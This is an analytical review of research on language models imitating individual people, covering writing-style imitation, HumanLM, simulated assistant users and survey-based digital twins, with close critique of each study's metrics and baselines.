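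Models have stock phrases, but these tend to be their own. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) counted "one of the most" 2,787 times in a large collection of machine-written text and 870 times in a large collection of human-written text.

Copying a writer's habit at the right frequency isn't enough if it appears in the wrong places. Zeng and Nini recall the case of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife Debbie and then sent emails in her name for almost three years. He noticed that she often used semicolons and copied the habit. Forensic linguists could still tell their writing apart because her semicolons had a different function in the sentence.

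### The models' own habits

Gupta and Ishihara also trained a program to identify the writer of a review as a human or one of the six models. It was right about 87% of the time, using only the frequencies of words and word pairs. It recognised more than 95% of the human reviews but less than 74% of Gemini's, which it most often mistook for human ones. Humans had written some of the sentences in Gemini's reviews, which helps explain the mistakes.

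Part of this accuracy may come from typography. The list of the most useful words contains "don't", "I've" and "you're" twice each. The program must have treated the two versions of each as different words, probably because one has a straight apostrophe and the other a curly one. If some models use curly apostrophes and most reviewers don't, the program could identify those models by their apostrophes alone. The same difference might also have raised the LUAR distances, and an impostor could remove it with find-and-replace. Testers could easily rule this out by converting all apostrophes to one kind before measuring anything.

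Newer models still have recognisable styles. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 stories and articles by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and it named the right company 98% of the time. But the models that wrote these texts were not trying to imitate a particular person, so the result doesn't show how well they could hide their style.

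### Which writers are easier to imitate

Some reviewers were much easier to imitate than others, and the best predictor was how consistently they wrote. For each person, Gupta and Ishihara compared the average distance between the six real reviews with the average distance of the imitations. The correlation was 0.66 for Gemini, 0.51 for Claude and between 0.38 and 0.45 for Grok and the two GPT models. DeepSeek's correlation of 0.23 was not significant.

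Some of this correlation is automatic, because an imitation can't be close to all three reviews in its prompt if they are far from one another. If the researchers averaged the three distances, and all the vectors have length 1, then

average distance = ½‖g − c‖² + d/3

where g is the imitation's vector, c is the average of the three reviews' vectors, and d is the average distance between those reviews. Among the 100 people, the average distance between reviews ranged from 0.0925 to 0.1497, so the last term adds between about 0.03 and 0.05. This can separate the easiest and hardest reviewers by only about 0.02. Gemini's results varied much more than that, since its average was 0.30 but about a third of its reviews were below 0.2648. Consistency therefore seems to make a real difference, at least as LUAR measures it.

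A plausible reason is that three reviews show a model most of a consistent writer's style, but may have little in common if the writer is erratic. All 100 reviewers were unusually consistent, so the success rates probably overstate how well the models would imitate people in general. People may be even harder to imitate from their chat histories, because a small sample might contain only their messages to family or only their messages to dates.

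People with a distinctive style weren't reliably easier or harder to imitate. The researchers measured how far each person's writing was from that of the most similar other reviewers, and the correlations between this distance and the imitations' distances from their targets were all between −0.16 and 0.15. This may depend on how they defined success, since an imitation only had to be close to its target, even if it was closer to somebody else. A distinctive style might well matter more in a test where the software has to pick the target out of a hundred people.

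For people who want to avoid being imitated, Gupta and Ishihara suggest that varying their style may work better than making it plainer.

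## HumanLM and the simulated users of AI assistants

Gemini's writing came close to the product reviewers' own, as measured by authorship software, largely because it reused their sentences. In *HUMANLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained HumanLM, a model from March 2026, to work out a person's opinions, feelings and intentions before writing a reply, without having to match the person's wording. By their scoring, it made more of the real person's points than models trained to reproduce real replies, but it still missed most of them.

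HumanLM's benchmark, Humanual, includes people's messages to AI assistants. To imitate someone well in these conversations, a model also has to react as that person would. If an assistant gets something wrong, Callum might complain, repeat himself, correct it or give up. Later tests showed that a model can come close to users' wording and still get these reactions wrong.

### Six states behind a reply

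Wu and colleagues treat a person's reply as the product of several mental *states*, which they sort into six dimensions. The examples in the table are possible readings of Callum's refusal, "9?? im on nights. also BOATS. no".

| Dimension | Definition | Callum's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | A general assumption about how people or the world work | Boat trips end badly |
| Goal | What the person is trying to do with the message | Get out of the trip |
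| Value | What the person thinks should matter | Work comes before a day out |
| Stance | Agreement or disagreement with something specific | Firmly against the nine o'clock ferry |
| Emotion | A feeling, with its strength and its object | Strong, comic horror of boats |
| Communication | Tone, and how the message is built | Blunt, with two quick reasons |

Unlike TwinVoice's capabilities, these dimensions don't cover memories or catchphrases separately, so the model could get every state right without knowing about the bad crossing.

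Some states are also much easier to read from a reply than others. Callum's goal and stance are obvious, but the belief attributed to him is a guess, because many others would fit the same seven words. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) point out in *MIMESIS* that HumanLM's states come from a judge's reading of the reply, and they prefer to train on users' own reports. Those reports come from *ThoughtTrace* (2026), a collection of chats with assistants in which users explained why they sent their messages.

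### States first, reply second

HumanLM is a version of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. For most of the data sets, it gets a profile of the person's interests, values and writing habits, which Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote from at most 20 of their earliest replies. HumanLM doesn't read the person's history itself. A profile of Callum would mention boats only if they came up in those 20 messages.

The training method is reinforcement learning. Ordinarily, the model writes several replies to the same message, a judge scores them against the held-out reply, and training makes the better ones more probable. Wu and colleagues argue that a single score for the whole reply is too vague. If one imitation turns Dee down but invents a birthday, and another mentions the night shifts but agrees to come anyway, both are partly right and may get the same score, which doesn't show which part of each reply was right.

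HumanLM is therefore also trained on single states. For example, it might generate four descriptions of the person's stance, and GPT-5 mini scores each from 0 to 1 for how well it fits the real reply. GPT-5 mini scores all four together, because scoring them one at a time may give a vague description the same full marks as a precise one. When HumanLM trains on whole replies, it reasons about the states before each reply and chooses which to emphasise. The test scores only the finished reply.

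### Scoring by key points

To score a reply, the judge picks out one to three key points in the real one and rates how well the imitation matches each, from 0 to 1. It then subtracts a penalty for irrelevant or invented content:

score = average match − penalty, or 0 if the result is negative

The key points of Callum's reply are that he isn't coming, he's on nights, and he hates boats. "cant, working" matches two of the three and scores 0.67. The polite imitation, which would probably get 2 out of 5 under TwinVoice's rubric, matches all three. It would still score 0.8 if the judge took off 0.2 for the pleasantries and extra length. This measure therefore penalizes a wrong voice much less than a wrong answer.

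For the state scores, the judge rates the same reply separately on each of six dimensions, and the table shows the average. Both kinds of score are out of 100. The alternatives to HumanLM include Qwen3-8B without further training, ordinary reinforcement learning on whole replies, and plain imitation (fine-tuning on the real replies).

| Data set | People | Reply score, HumanLM | Reply score, best alternative | State score, HumanLM | State score, best alternative | State score, plain imitation |
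|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube comments on news | 10,900 | 9.6 | 7.9 | 12.7 | 11.3 | 6.2 |
| Amazon book reviews | 209 | 18.5 | 13.6 | 29.5 | 29.4 | 18.0 |
| Reddit replies about personal disputes | 4,567 | 25.6 | 23.8 | 35.5 | 33.4 | 17.0 |
| Comments on political blogs | 5,303 | 12.6 | 10.9 | 18.4 | 17.1 | 8.8 |
| Chats with AI assistants | 4,801 | 6.1 | 5.8 | 10.8 | 11.4 | 9.9 |
| Enron emails | 399 | 6.7 | 5.9 | 28.4 | 26.4 | 24.8 |

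HumanLM had the highest reply score on every data set, beating the best alternative by an average of 16.3%, but its average score was only 13.2 out of 100. Part of that shortfall is unavoidable, but nobody can say how much because, as in TwinVoice, each message has only one real reply.

HumanLM's lead in state scores is smaller, and on chats with assistants ordinary reinforcement learning did better. On book reviews, HumanLM's reply score was 36% above the best alternative's, while its state score was practically the same. This may be because the reply rubric explicitly penalizes text much longer than the real reply, and the state rubric doesn't. HumanLM may have gained partly by leaving out unnecessary points, which is an improvement but doesn't require a better understanding of the person.

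### What plain imitation got wrong

Plain imitation had the lowest average reply score, 6.5, compared with 9.5 for the untrained model. Its replies copied people's tone well, but they were too long and often took the opposite side from the real person. The length penalty can't fully explain the low score, because plain imitation's state scores were also poor. On the Reddit disputes, it scored 22.7 for stance, compared with 38.8 for the untrained model and 49.9 for HumanLM.

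In IMPersona, by contrast, fine-tuning on a person's messages worked better than prompting much larger models. But IMPersona fine-tuned each model on one person's messages, while Humanual trains one model on hundreds or thousands of people, and its news commenters wrote only about four comments each. Fine-tuning on such data teaches a model how commenters in general write, so only the short profile indicates what a particular commenter thinks. The result is a good reason not to train a single model to imitate many people, but it provides little evidence about training on ten years of one person's texts.

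### One rubric for training and testing

GPT-5 mini supplied the rewards in training and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the test, so HumanLM couldn't raise its test score by learning preferences specific to the training judge. But both judges used the same scoring rules. If those rules give too little weight to something, such as Callum's spelling, the model can learn to ignore it and lose almost nothing on the test. The circular scoring in PersonalBench was a similar problem.

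The shared rules matter most when comparing HumanLM with plain imitation, which was not trained on them. The comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning is fairer because that method used the same rewards for whole replies. HumanLM averaged 13.2, against 10.4 for the stronger version of ordinary reinforcement learning, and this lead is therefore better evidence that practising on states helps.

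Wu and colleagues made two further checks. Gemini 3 Pro ranked the models in the same order as Claude, but only on the political comments. They also used vectors to compare the meaning of real and simulated replies, a measure they had not used in training. HumanLM averaged 45.7 out of 100, ordinary reinforcement learning with reasoning 43.7, and the untrained model with reasoning 42.5. This order matches the judge's, but HumanLM's lead is much smaller than on the judge's scores.

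### People compare the replies with their own

In a test with people, 111 online workers answered questions about their values and communication style, and the researchers used the answers to make a profile of each worker. Each worker then wrote a reply to a Reddit post about a personal dispute and compared it with replies from HumanLM and two of the alternatives. 41.4% of the workers found HumanLM's reply the most similar to their own, while 30.6% chose the reply from the untrained model with reasoning and 27.9% chose the one from ordinary reinforcement learning with reasoning. If the workers had guessed, each model would have been chosen about a third of the time.

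A 41.4% share of 111 people has a 95% confidence interval of about 32% to 51%, so it isn't clearly above a third. Tests on the full similarity ratings, from 1 to 10, were more sensitive and favoured HumanLM over both alternatives (p = 0.028 and 0.003). These tests were one-sided, meaning they could detect only an advantage for HumanLM. A two-sided test would roughly double the first p-value to 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

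Before they saw the simulated replies, participants also had to describe their own reply's stance, emotion, belief, value, goal and communication style. This may have led them to judge similarity by the same qualities HumanLM was trained on. Plain imitation wasn't among the three models, so the study didn't test whether people would also have ranked it last.

HumanLM's average similarity rating was 6.5 out of 10, which looks far better than its benchmark scores, but many people would say much the same about these disputes. In one post, two women hide their stepsister's passport so that she will have to stay at home and babysit, and her father cancels the family holiday. A model with no information about the participant could predict that they'd side with the father. Testing HumanLM with somebody else's profile would show how much of the 6.5 depends on information about the participant.

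### Callum uses an assistant

Callum asks an AI assistant to write a message to his ward manager, asking to swap his Saturday night shift for Tuesday night. The assistant writes three paragraphs and gets the day wrong, putting Thursday instead of Tuesday. He answers "too long". The next draft is shorter but still has the wrong day, so he writes "TUES". The third draft is right, and he copies it and closes the window without saying thanks.

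An imitation of him might reply "perfect ty" to the first draft. The reply is short and in lower case, like his own messages, so a program that compares writing styles could easily accept it, but it approves a useless draft. It also ends the conversation two messages early. Scores that compare messages in pairs can't include his complaint and his correction, because the imitation sent nothing to pair them with.

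*UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, October 2026) reports wording and reactions separately for this reason. The benchmark takes 150 conversations with a Chinese AI assistant and has a model take over the user's side partway through. It then compares the model's messages and feedback, such as likes, dislikes and requests for a new answer, with what the real user did next.

The model gets a profile with seven facts about the user: age, region, schooling, role in life, price of phone, use of AI and how often they give feedback. Millions of people could share such a profile. To make the language more realistic, the prompt also includes three messages that users sent after similar answers from an assistant. They are retrieved from 135,915 follow-up messages in about 36,000 conversations, not from the target person's own history.

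With these examples, 11 of 12 models came closer to the real users' messages in meaning, though usually by only about 0.01 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The twelfth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, fell from 0.57 to 0.46. The examples didn't reliably improve feedback. On each of three measures, only three of ten models improved, and the average change was slightly negative. This makes sense because a stranger's message saying "too long" shows the model how users phrase a complaint, but not whether this user would complain about this answer. Callum's own past messages might better predict that, but the experiment didn't test them.

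### Close in style, wrong in behaviour

The rankings also changed with the measure. Tencent's Hunyuan-3 was closest to real users in style, with a similarity of 0.86, and GPT-5.2 was furthest, at 0.57 or less. But without the retrieved examples, GPT-5.2's messages were the closest in meaning. GPT-5.2 repeated itself much more than real users did, with a repetition rate 0.18 to 0.19 higher. Claude Opus 4.8 was within 0.01 of real users' rate, although its style was only moderately similar to theirs.

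Hunyuan-3 had a different weakness. At each turn, the simulated user rates the assistant from 1 to 5 on progress, emotional fit, ease of reading and manner of engagement, and in 82% of conversations Hunyuan-3 left all four ratings unchanged after the first turn. A simulated Callum with this weakness could write just like him but be as satisfied with the third draft as with the first. When Hong and colleagues later explained to models what each rating means and required evidence for it, such unchanging ratings were rare. But they used other models, so the instructions may not be the only reason for the improvement.

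The profile did affect how often simulated users gave feedback, perhaps too much. In a larger run, users labelled "silent" gave an explicit signal in 7.8% of simulated conversations, and those labelled "lenient" did so in more than 97%. Yet the benchmark can label a real person lenient for giving two likes and no dislikes in a month. The model seems to have turned an occasional habit into a constant one, as the imitation in the Personal Imitation Game did with "Yo bruh".

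### Corrections and endings

A simulated user can also be too helpful. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a real user complained that a program wasn't updating properly, while the model playing that user identified the faulty lines of code and said how to fix them. Another simulated user asked for a logo and a banner, received only instructions for making them elsewhere, and called the result "perfect".

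Zhou and colleagues score each simulated user against the particular person it stands for. A model judge checks whether it keeps the person's goal and requirements. It also checks whether it applies the person's own standards for accepting work:

conformance = standards applied / (standards applied + standards violated)

If Callum insists on the right day, a short text and no "Dear", and his imitation enforces the first two but accepts "Dear", its conformance is 2/3. Standards that never come up don't count. The persona score averages conformance with similarity of style, so matching Callum's spelling can't fully make up for approving the wrong day.

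To test such scores, Zhou and colleagues sabotaged simulated users in ten ways, for example by telling them to approve broken work. None of the four earlier sets of scores detected more than six of the ten faults, and some of their overall scores were higher for the users who approved broken work. The new set detected all ten, partly because it was designed to fill the gaps found in the earlier ones. A fault is also easier to detect in an average over many conversations than in a single one. In matched pairs, the best of the new scores for individual conversations ranked the user who approved broken work below the normal one only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

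In *Before You Say It* (2026), the model reads examples of how a person communicated in similar situations, then describes what kind of thing they will do next and how confident it is in that prediction. It does not predict their wording. For Callum, a good answer would be that he'll reject the draft without explaining why.

Stopping is easier to score, because the real conversation shows when it happened. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) replays a real conversation and, at each user turn, has the model either write a message or end the chat. Writing a message is correct at every turn the real user took, and ending the chat is correct after the last one. In this test, a model fine-tuned on users' messages matched real users better than role-playing models did on meaning and stopping, as well as on typos and length, so plain imitation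 can teach a model more than surface style.

### Learning how one user behaves

Replaying the real conversation keeps the comparison simple, but it also prevents the imitation's mistakes from affecting later turns. If the simulated Callum accepts the first draft when the real Callum complained, the replay continues as if he had complained. In *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (October 2026), Mehri, Laban and colleagues let the simulated user hold a whole new conversation and then compare it with the real one.

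The simulator works from two short descriptions, one of the task and one of how the user behaves, so the same behaviour can be paired with a new task. A general model tends to describe behaviour with words like "direct" and "curious", which give a simulator little to act on. The researchers trained a small model, UserRepGen-4B, to write more useful descriptions. It writes a description, other models play the user from it, and judges explain in words how the result differs from the real user. The model then revises the description, and training teaches it to write the revised version straight away. It described one user as asking short factual questions, giving no background, and moving on without commenting on the answer.

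The judge compares the conversations on five criteria: writing style, engagement, requests, reactions to the assistant, and background information. Engagement includes how long the user persists and where they stop, and reactions include corrections and complaints. The judge ignores the topic and allows for differences in the assistant's answers. It then gives an overall score from 1 to 10.

Scores averaged 3.41 over 700 conversations with descriptions by the untrained small model, 3.90 with descriptions by GPT-5.5, and 4.95 with descriptions by UserRepGen-4B. The small trained UserRepGen-4B therefore beat GPT-5.5, a much stronger general model, by about a point. The published averages cover only the overall score, so they don't show whether the gain came from better spelling or from stopping at the right moment.

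As with HumanLM, the training and the test used different models as judges but nearly the same rubric. In the test, GPT-5.4 mini played the user and the assistant and also judged the conversations. To check its rankings, the researchers ranked 100 pairs of simulated conversations themselves, without seeing its scores or which description each conversation was based on, and agreed with it on 88. They left out pairs that it had scored equally, which are probably the hardest to tell apart.

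A more basic limitation of the 4.95 is that UserRepGen-4B wrote each description from the same conversation the simulator then had to reproduce. An imitation of Callum would have to predict how he'd behave in a conversation he hasn't had yet.

Mehri and colleagues tested this on 147 people with at least two conversations each. They gave the simulator the task from one conversation and a description of behaviour from elsewhere. Even a random stranger's description made the simulator much more realistic than no description, apparently because it stopped the model from behaving like an assistant. A description from the same person's other conversation was modestly better than a stranger's for every trained version of the model. This suggests that most of what carries over to a new task is how to act like a user, and only a little is specific to the person.

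Even that little can help identify someone. GPT-5.4 mini had to pick out a person's other conversation from four, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. It was right 44% of the time when it read the full conversations, and 51% when it read only UserRepGen-4B's descriptions of behaviour. With 147 people, that difference could be due to chance, but both results are well above 25%. Mehri and colleagues warn that such descriptions could be used to link anonymous conversations to the same user.

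## Twin-2K-500: checking opinions against the person's own answers

If an imitation of Callum approves a draft that he rejected, nobody can find out whether he would have rejected it on another day, because the conversation happened only once. Questionnaires allow a stricter test. The person and the imitation choose from the same fixed answers, so anyone can count the matches, and the person can answer again later to show how consistent they are. Neither TwinVoice nor the Individual Turing Test has a second answer from the same person. TwinVoice counts an opinion only if it repeats one in the history, and the friends in the Individual Turing Test judged whether an opinion was plausible for the volunteer.

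In the largest experiments with questionnaires, researchers build digital twins from survey answers or interviews they collected for the purpose, not from chat histories. These are probably much better evidence of someone's opinions than their messages, since Callum, for example, may never have texted anyone about taxes or the courts.

### Five hundred questions, 88 of them twice

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,058 Americans in four rounds, which took each person about two and a half hours in total. The first three rounds had 500 questions. More than half were about personality, and the rest covered demographics, reasoning, economic choices, classic experiments on biased judgement, and whether the person would buy certain products at certain prices. The fourth round repeated 88 of the questions two to four weeks after people first answered them.

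GPT-4.1 mini read each person's other answers and predicted those 88. Its accuracy was 71.7%, with partial credit for near misses on numerical questions. By the same measure, people matched their own earlier answers 81.7% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a *normalised accuracy* of about 88%, which makes the twins seem nearly as accurate as the people themselves.

But random guessing had an accuracy of 59.2%, so its normalised accuracy is 72%. It is more informative to ask how far the twins got from guessing towards the retest:

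(71.7 − 59.2) / (81.7 − 59.2) = 0.56

Even 56% may overstate how much the twins captured about each person, because a model can beat random guessing just by knowing what most people would say. On some questions, nearly all the twins gave the same answer. According to the journal version, *Database Report* (2025), 98.8% of the twins knew how many African countries are in the United Nations, compared with about 10% of the people. Another question offered a vaccine with a 5% risk of death against a flu with a 10% risk. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, but only 4% of twins did.

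### Nineteen new studies

Most of the same researchers then joined a larger team for a harder test, described in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025). They invited the participants back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies had 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms or willingness to share a particular article. The researchers preregistered the studies, recording the outcomes and main measures in advance. *Science Advances* published the work in 2026, and its abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, has the same main result.

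Each twin ran on GPT-4.1, with all of the person's earlier answers in the prompt. For comparison, the researchers also ran the model with only 14 demographic facts about the person, and with no information about them. The last is a *no-history baseline*, which shows how well the model does without knowing who it is imitating.

They measured accuracy as

accuracy = 1 − (distance between the two answers / range of the scale)

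If Callum picks 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and his twin picks 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. This measure is lenient, since random guesses would score 0.71 on average for someone who picks 4.

The researchers also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers for each outcome. This measures whether people who gave higher answers had twins that also gave higher answers.

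| What the model knew | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All of the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The model scored 0.734 when given no information about the person, so nearly nine tenths of the twins' advantage over random answers came from the model's general knowledge. Twins given 500 of the person's answers did not score significantly differently from twins given 14 demographic facts (p = 0.37).

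The correlations show more benefit from the history. The baseline's correlation is above zero because in some studies different people saw different versions of a question, and the model's answers varied with the version.

### What a correlation of 0.20 means

Suppose Callum and Dee both rate how likely they are to share a news story, and Callum's twin gives a higher rating than Dee's twin. If the ratings are roughly bell-shaped, the probability that Callum's own rating is also higher than Dee's is

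1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

where r is the correlation. For r = 0.20 this is 56%, and a coin toss would be right 50% of the time. Peng and colleagues compare 0.20 to the correlation between height and intelligence, which is real but of little use for guessing how clever a particular tall person is.

A twin can improve on correlation without becoming more accurate. In an example adapted from Peng and colleagues, Callum rates his feeling of lacking control at 2 out of 7, and his friend Dee rates hers at 4. A model given only their demographics might answer 3 for both. Given their full histories, it might answer 3 for Callum and 5 for Dee. All four answers are off by one point, so accuracy stays at 0.83, but the second pair correctly places Dee above Callum. In the real data for this question, the full history raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 and accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

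Correlation is therefore the better sign that a model has learned something about individuals. But an imitation also has to match the person's actual answers. Dee's answer of 4 is neutral, so a twin that answers 5 for her is expressing an opinion she doesn't hold.

People's own inconsistency can't explain much of the low correlation. By the noise formula used earlier for PersonalBench, a true correlation of 0.28 would appear as 0.20 if people's answers had a reliability of only 0.5 and the twins' answers had no noise.

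The survey data may be a bigger limitation. Peng and colleagues trained XGBoost, a standard program that combines many small decision trees, to predict each outcome from the same 500 answers. Unlike the twins, XGBoost could learn from other participants' answers to the question it was predicting. Even with 650 people to learn from, its correlation stayed below 0.29. This suggests that someone's personality scores and economic choices help only a little in predicting whether they would share a particular article. The correlation might be higher with more participants, since 650 is few for a program that uses hundreds of answers from each person.

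Other models didn't help much either. The researchers tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, among others, and the best correlation from any set-up was 0.232.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues also looked for patterns in the twins' mistakes. This analysis was exploratory, so its results are less secure than the preregistered ones.

| Distortion | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Too little individuality | The twins' answers varied less than people's answers on 154 of 164 outcomes |
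| Stereotyping | On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' answers were 0.132 away from those of the model with only demographic facts, and 0.252 away from the person's own |
| Uneven representation | Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics |
| Ideological bias | Twins trusted other people more than their human counterparts did, and were more accepting of hiring by algorithm |
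| Hyper-rationality | Twins tended to know all the facts, and were less prone to some common biases |

Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'* describes stereotyping as answering as an average "woman" rather than as an individual one. A stereotyped twin of Callum would give the opinions of a typical nurse his age, and might be right fairly often.

The evidence for the first two distortions counts less against the twins than it seems to, because a good forecaster with little information should also stay close to the average. If a twin's information has a correlation of only 0.20 with people's answers, the guesses with the smallest squared error would vary just a fifth as much as the answers do. Such guesses would be closer to a generic answer than to the person's own, which is sensible for a forecast but bad for an imitation. A market researcher who replaced 1,000 respondents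 with these forecasts would wrongly conclude that hardly anybody has strong opinions.

The twins' hyper-rationality is harder to excuse, because they had read their counterparts' wrong answers to dozens of knowledge and reasoning questions and still answered new ones correctly. The classic experiments can also make the twins seem more human than they are. People tend to stay with the default option, and the twins did the same in a famous experiment on this effect but not in a new one. They may have learned the famous result from their training data.

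The average correlation of 0.20 may be too high an estimate for opinions, because the correlation was lower for political outcomes and for those where one answer is more socially acceptable than another.

### Two-hour interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) got much better results from the two-hour interviews mentioned earlier. An AI interviewer asked 1,052 American adults to tell their life stories, then asked about subjects such as race and experiences of arrest. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, took a personality test and played several economic games, and later repeated all three.

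*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, the paper's first version, reported that the twins were 85% as accurate on the survey as people's own retests. In 2026, the researchers repeated the analysis with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and renamed the paper *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They dropped 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview. They also gave some twins the person's other survey answers, but never the answer the twin had to predict.

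The first column of figures in this table comes from the new version, and the other two are calculated from it. For the twins with both an interview and survey answers, normalised accuracy is 72.8 / 79.5, or 92%. The last column measures how much of the accuracy gap between the most common answer and the retest the twins close. For the same twins, this is (72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3), or 67%.

| Source of the answers | Match with the person | Normalised accuracy | Progress from common answer to retest |
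|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% | 44% | below zero |
| The most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Twin with demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Twin with the interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Twin with interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Predicting the most common answer for everyone gives a normalised accuracy of 75%, even though it ignores every difference between people. On a question where nine people in ten agree, it is right 90% of the time but wrong about every dissenter, and those are the opinions an imitation most needs to get right. The twin given only demographic facts did hardly any better. Twins given the interview closed half of the remaining gap to 100%, a substantial gain but much less impressive than 87% suggests.

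A twin can also score higher than the person's own retest, so the retest is not a true ceiling. Suppose Callum is unsure whether ferries are safe, and has an 80% chance of answering no on any given day. His answers on two separate days will match 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A twin that always answers no will match him 80% of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 118% (0.80 / 0.68). A twin with a normalised accuracy of 92% may therefore be further from the best possible score than it appears.

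Park and colleagues also tested directly for individuality, using 200 of the participants. When twins were given only demographic facts, their answers matched the person's 61% of the time and matched those of a model given no information about the person 75% of the time. When twins were given the interview and survey answers, they matched the person 73% of the time and the uninformed model 64% of the time. This is good evidence that the model used the information it was given about the individual.

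### Why the results differ

Differences in how closely the history matched the test questions probably explain much of the disagreement. The General Social Survey covers politics, religion, family and work, as did much of the interview. Even after the researchers removed the overlapping questions, the interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave some basis for inferring it for about four in ten. Peng and colleagues mostly had to predict how people would react to unfamiliar material from their answers to personality tests and puzzles.

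The economic games support this explanation. In these games people made choices such as how much money to share with a stranger, which the two-hour life-story interview barely covered. Twins with interviews and survey answers predicted these choices no better than twins with only demographic facts. Their average errors were 0.29 and 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, and predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28.

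The newer model may also have contributed, although Peng and colleagues gained little from changing models. The simplest way to find out would be to run their 19 studies on Claude Opus 5.5, but nobody has published such a run.

Some of the apparent disagreement comes from how the correlations were calculated. Peng and colleagues point out that the 2024 version correlated answers across questions for each person, whereas they correlated answers across people for each question. The first kind of correlation can be high even if the twin has no information about the individual. For example, nearly everyone likes holidays more than parking fines, so a twin that predicts this will correlate highly with Callum's answers and with nearly everyone else's.

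In the personality results, for example, the scores of twins given only demographic facts had a correlation of 0.73 with people's own scores on five traits, apparently calculated across the traits within each person. Yet the twins' average error was 0.65 points on a five-point scale, the same as if they had given everyone the average score.

Three of the researchers behind the interview study have since founded Simile, which develops simulations of people, and a fourth owns shares in it. They designed the study and collected the data before founding the company, but revised the paper afterwards. For privacy reasons they haven't made the interviews public, so outsiders can't fully check the result. Twin-2K-500 and the data from the 19 studies are public.

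### What a test with chat histories would need

A chat-based test of opinions could borrow most of this design. People would hand over their messages and fill in a questionnaire, and a model would use the messages to predict their answers. The nearest existing test is *HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025), in which a chatbot interviewed 54 people about healthcare, surveillance cameras or housing rules. GPT-4o then predicted their further opinions and was right 74.7% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 58.6% when it had only the same person's answers about a different topic. The published sample question has two possible answers, and if the rest are similar, guessing would score 50%.

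This matters even more for ordinary messages, since nobody steers them towards the questionnaire's subjects. Callum's texts about boats will reveal little about his views on surveillance cameras. Testers should report separate scores for opinions Callum states outright in the history, opinions a reader could infer from it, and opinions for which it contains no evidence. Otherwise, a low score could mean either that the model is bad at understanding people or that Callum never mentioned the subject.

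A person's style may matter little for predicting their opinions. When Park and colleagues replaced the interviews with bullet-point summaries, which removed the person's way of speaking, accuracy on the survey fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%. Cutting a random 80% of each interview lowered it to 67.1%. A model might predict opinions well from a modest amount of relevant material, even if it can't write a convincing text message as that person.

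The retest should follow soon after the first questionnaire, and both should come soon after the history ends, so that people's changes of mind don't count as the model's mistakes. In Li and colleagues' retest after 14 days, people's answers matched their earlier opinions 84.8% of the time. But that figure comes from only 13 people, too few to show exactly how much GPT-4o could have improved.

The no-history baseline only requires running the model again without the messages. In *Separating Memory and Workflow Effects in Predicting Individual Answers* (2026), adding a person's interview history to the question raised the score for content by 0.062 to 0.087, depending on the model. According to the paper, this gain includes the effect of conversational context as well as knowledge of the person.

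Giving the model a stranger's history would help to separate the two, but it can also mislead the model. In *Necessary for What?*, a November 2026 paper on survey respondents, models given eight of each person's earlier answers reproduced 16.5% of the differences between groups in Pew Research Center surveys. Adding the person's own demographic profile raised this to 41.8%, and adding somebody else's lowered it to 9.0%. A comparison with the wrong profile alone would have exaggerated the value of the right one. A chat-based test should therefore include both a stranger's history and no history as baselines.

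Suppose Callum answers 100 questions and gives the same answer to 82 of them two weeks later. The model matches 62 of his original answers without his messages and 71 with them. The messages therefore close (71 − 62) / (82 − 62), or 45%, of the gap between the model's score without them and Callum's own consistency. This gain could still be luck. If the messages corrected 15 answers and spoiled 6, the p-value would be 0.08.

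One person is also too few to calculate a correlation across people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.20 on a single question, testers would need about 194 people. IMPersona had only twelve targets. Averaging over many questions would reduce the number of people needed, but collecting private messages from even fifty would be difficult. A smaller test could at least check whether Callum's imitation agrees with Callum more often than with Dee.

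Even a well-designed questionnaire only shows how people answer questionnaires. Callum might tick "agree" next to "Ferries are a safe way to travel", because he knows they are, and still text "BOATS. no" when Dee invites him on a ferry trip. An imitation that also ticks "agree" has his considered opinion right, but it might accept Dee's invitation.
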